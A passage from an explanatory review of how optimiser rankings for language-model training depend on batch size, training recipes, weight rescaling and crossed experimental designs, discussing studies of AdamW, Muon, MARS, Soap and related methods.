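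Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.5. Each step of gradient descent halves the error in the steep direction but removes only 0.5% of it in the flat one. Newton's method halves both errors, but it also makes the noise in the flat direction 100 times as large. With only ten steps on very large batches, Newton's method does better, because there is little noise to amplify and gradient descent still has $0.995^{10}\approx95\%$ of its flat-direction error left. With 2,000 steps on small batches, gradient descent does better, because it removes nearly all of that error without amplifying the noise. Dang and colleagues prove that the ranking can reverse in this way even when both methods use their best learning rate and momentum.

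So batch size can change which optimiser wins, even after careful tuning. But this experiment left out MARS and AdEMAMix, and a matrix-based optimiser won at 128,000 tokens per batch. Semenov and colleagues found AdEMAMix ahead at almost the same batch size, in longer runs. Small batches alone don't remove the advantage of matrix-based optimisers over Adam.

Research by other teams supports parts of both rankings. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters (8 billion active for each token). Muon matched or beat AdamW at the ordinary batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that AdEMAMix beat AdamW even without a search for its best settings. Both results are comparisons with AdamW, so they don't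 show whether MARS is better than Muon. To find out, someone would have to train both optimisers under both teams' settings.

### Recipes built around one optimiser

Some researchers doubt that identical settings make a comparison neutral. In *Understanding Adam and AdamW through Proximal Updates, Scale Freeness and Relaxed Smoothness*, Orabona repeats a suggestion from a December 2020 blog post that Adam might be the best algorithm because people only keep using architectures on which it works. If researchers try each new architecture with Adam and drop the ones that train badly, the ones they keep will suit Adam. Another optimiser might have done very well on the architectures they dropped. In her 2020 essay on the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker similarly argues that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software.

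This idea is hard to test directly because nobody has a list of the dropped architectures. Its strongest version can't be right, since Muon often beats AdamW on architectures that people developed with AdamW. But some parts of a network can suit one optimiser better than another. Khona and colleagues found that Muon models trained better when AdamW updated the small convolutions in their Mamba layers, which are an alternative to attention layers.

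The evidence about training recipes is better. The paper that introduced Soap used default settings from a popular code base and reported that Soap beat AdamW. Semenov and colleagues trained a 583-million-parameter model with a similar batch size and training length but changed three of those defaults. They lowered the final learning rate from 10% of the peak to 1%, raised weight decay to 0.1, and removed a loss term called z-loss. AdamW then beat Soap. A team that used the original defaults for both optimisers would have matched their settings and still ranked Soap above AdamW.

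Recipes can grow up around a newer method too. Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, introduced a version of Muon that first adjusts each gradient for the typical inputs to its layer. They tested it on recipes from the modded-nanogpt speed contest and warn that the later ones are "heavily optimized around the original Muon update". These are the final validation losses:

| Recipe | AdamW | Muon | Newton-Muon |
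|---|---|---|---|
| Early record (number 4) | 3.3801 | 3.2793 | 3.2611 |
| Later record (about number 28) | 3.4628 | 3.2787 | 3.2739 |
| Record 17 in a longer contest | not run | 2.9196 | 2.9183 |

Newton-Muon's lead over Muon shrinks from 0.018 on the early recipe to 0.005 and 0.001 on the others, while Muon's lead over AdamW grows from 0.10 to 0.18. We would expect both changes if contestants had gradually fitted the recipe to Muon. The table doesn't prove this explanation, because the recipes also differ in model size and amount of text, Du and Su tuned Newton-Muon's learning rate only on the early recipe, and the early results come from single runs.

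### One function, two sets of weights

Two networks can have the same architecture and compute exactly the same function but still train differently. An attention layer compares tokens using the product of its query and key matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves every output unchanged, but it halves the gradient of the enlarged matrix and doubles the gradient of the shrunken one.

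Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, illustrates the problem with a model that has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss $\tfrac12(ab)^2$. The starting points $(1,1)$ and $(c,1/c)$ give the same product and the same loss, 0.5. Adam's first step moves every weight by the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient, so the products become

$$(1-\eta)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (c-\eta)\left(\tfrac1c-\eta\right).$$

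With $\eta=0.01$ and $c=1{,}000$, the first product is 0.98 and the second is about −9, so the loss falls to 0.48 from the first starting point and rises to about 40 from the second. Kim proves that no standard optimiser, including gradient descent, AdamW and Lion, keeps two such models equivalent when both use the same learning rate.

The effect can be large in real training. Kim trained a language model with 124 million parameters, rescaled pairs of its matrices in this way, and continued training with AdamW. At the restart, the rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001, but after another 5,000 steps, the rescaled model's perplexity was 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the unchanged model (averages over seven seeds). Rebalancing the matrices during training removed almost all of the gap.

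The rescaling in this test was deliberately extreme, with factors that grew from layer to layer. Still, Kim found that query and key matrices in a public model, Pythia 410M, had drifted apart in size by a factor of up to about 6 during ordinary training. To match two runs properly, researchers therefore need to match the initial weights or their scales, as well as the form of the network. In a separate test, rescaling raised Lion's perplexity from 24.15 to 58.32, but that test rescaled more pairs of matrices than the main AdamW test and trained for half as long. Kim's results therefore show that both optimisers depend on how the function is written as weights, but not that rewriting it would change which one performs better.

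### Rankings with a stated setting

A ranking can still be fair if the claim includes its setting. "MARS beats D-Muon on this 720-million-parameter model, with this code, batch size and tuning procedure" can be true alongside the opposite claim about another setting. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) had already found that rankings depend on the setting. It tested every combination of 15 optimisers, eight problems, four tuning budgets and four learning-rate schedules, 1,920 in all. As Wen and colleagues summarise it, the best optimiser depended on the problem, and unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups.

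I think this response is right about fairness, but nobody will train a model in exactly the published setting, and a list of settings doesn't show users which changes would matter. The stability Semenov and colleagues found between similar models helps rule out some changes as important, while the reversal between Soap and AdamW identifies some that are.

### Crossing methods with settings

Researchers can find out which parts of a setting matter with a crossed experiment, which trains every method in every setting. Here are invented losses for MARS and Muon with each team's recipe:

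| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 3.00 | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| Muon | 3.02 | 2.92 | 2.97 |
| Muon's lead | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

MARS is better with recipe 1 and Muon is better with recipe 2, so two teams that each used a different recipe would correctly report opposite rankings. Changing from recipe 1 to recipe 2 lowers the loss by 0.04 for MARS and by 0.10 for Muon. The difference, 0.06, is the interaction between method and recipe. If the interaction were zero, Muon's lead would be the same with both recipes. Instead, it is six times Muon's average lead, so the average lead is little help for choosing an optimiser.

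For the same precision, measuring an interaction takes four times as many runs as measuring the lead with one recipe. If each loss has standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and each cell of the table has $n$ runs, the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ for the lead and $2\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the interaction. The interaction therefore needs twice as many runs per cell, and it uses four cells instead of two.

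Researchers could separate the three suggested causes of the optimiser dispute by testing every combination of two batch sizes, two ranges of learning rates, and shared or separate learning rates for the embeddings. That makes eight settings, and comparing two optimisers in each would require 16 hyperparameter searches. Changing one factor at a time would take less compute but could miss an effect that appears only when several factors change together.

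### Switching optimisers after pretraining

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, ran a real crossed experiment. Earlier studies had suggested that a model pretrained with one optimiser suffers if people fine-tune it with another. The team pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters using seven different mixtures of AdamW and Muon steps, from all AdamW to all Muon. They then fine-tuned each model with the same seven mixtures, which gave 49 combinations with three fine-tuning runs each. They split each average score into four parts:

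$$X_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ the effect of the pretraining mixture, $\beta_j$ the effect of the fine-tuning mixture, and $\gamma_{ij}$ the interaction. If matching the optimisers helped, $\gamma_{ij}$ would be positive for matched pairs. It was −0.2 points for AdamW followed by AdamW and 0.2 for Muon followed by Muon, with no clear pattern in between. Matching reduced how much the models forgot of their original text but didn't improve their test scores.

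When the team continued pretraining on the original kind of text, keeping the same optimiser seemed to work better than switching, as long as every pair of optimisers used the same learning rate. The advantage vanished once each pair used its own best learning rate. Switching had seemed worse only because the learning rate was wrong for those pairs.

The team also repeated the four extreme combinations with eight times as much pretraining text. These are the average scores on six tests:

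| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon | Muon's advantage in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 1× Chinchilla | 15.8 | 17.2 | 1.4 |
| Muon, 1× Chinchilla | 17.0 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| AdamW, 8× Chinchilla | 22.0 | 21.9 | −0.1 |
| Muon, 8× Chinchilla | 24.7 | 27.6 | 2.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that people can choose the fine-tuning optimiser largely independently of the pretraining one. The results at 1× support this, because the interaction is only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 based on the published standard deviations. At 8×, the interaction is 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, which is a substantial advantage for matching the two optimisers. However, Muon had the higher average on five of six public models pretrained with AdamW, although most of the differences were small.

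The interaction at 8× could also come from the particular models, since each row of the table starts from a single pretrained model. The AdamW model may have been unusually weak. Its pretraining loss was 0.064 higher than the Muon model's, whereas Wen and colleagues found a gap of only 0.004 with the same model dimensions, mix of text and training length. Zhao and colleagues' AdamW model finished 0.049 above Wen and colleagues' model, while the Muon losses in the two studies differ by only about 0.01. Zhao and colleagues took the AdamW hyperparameters from Wen and colleagues' search, so even carefully tuned settings may no longer be the best when another team uses them in its own code.
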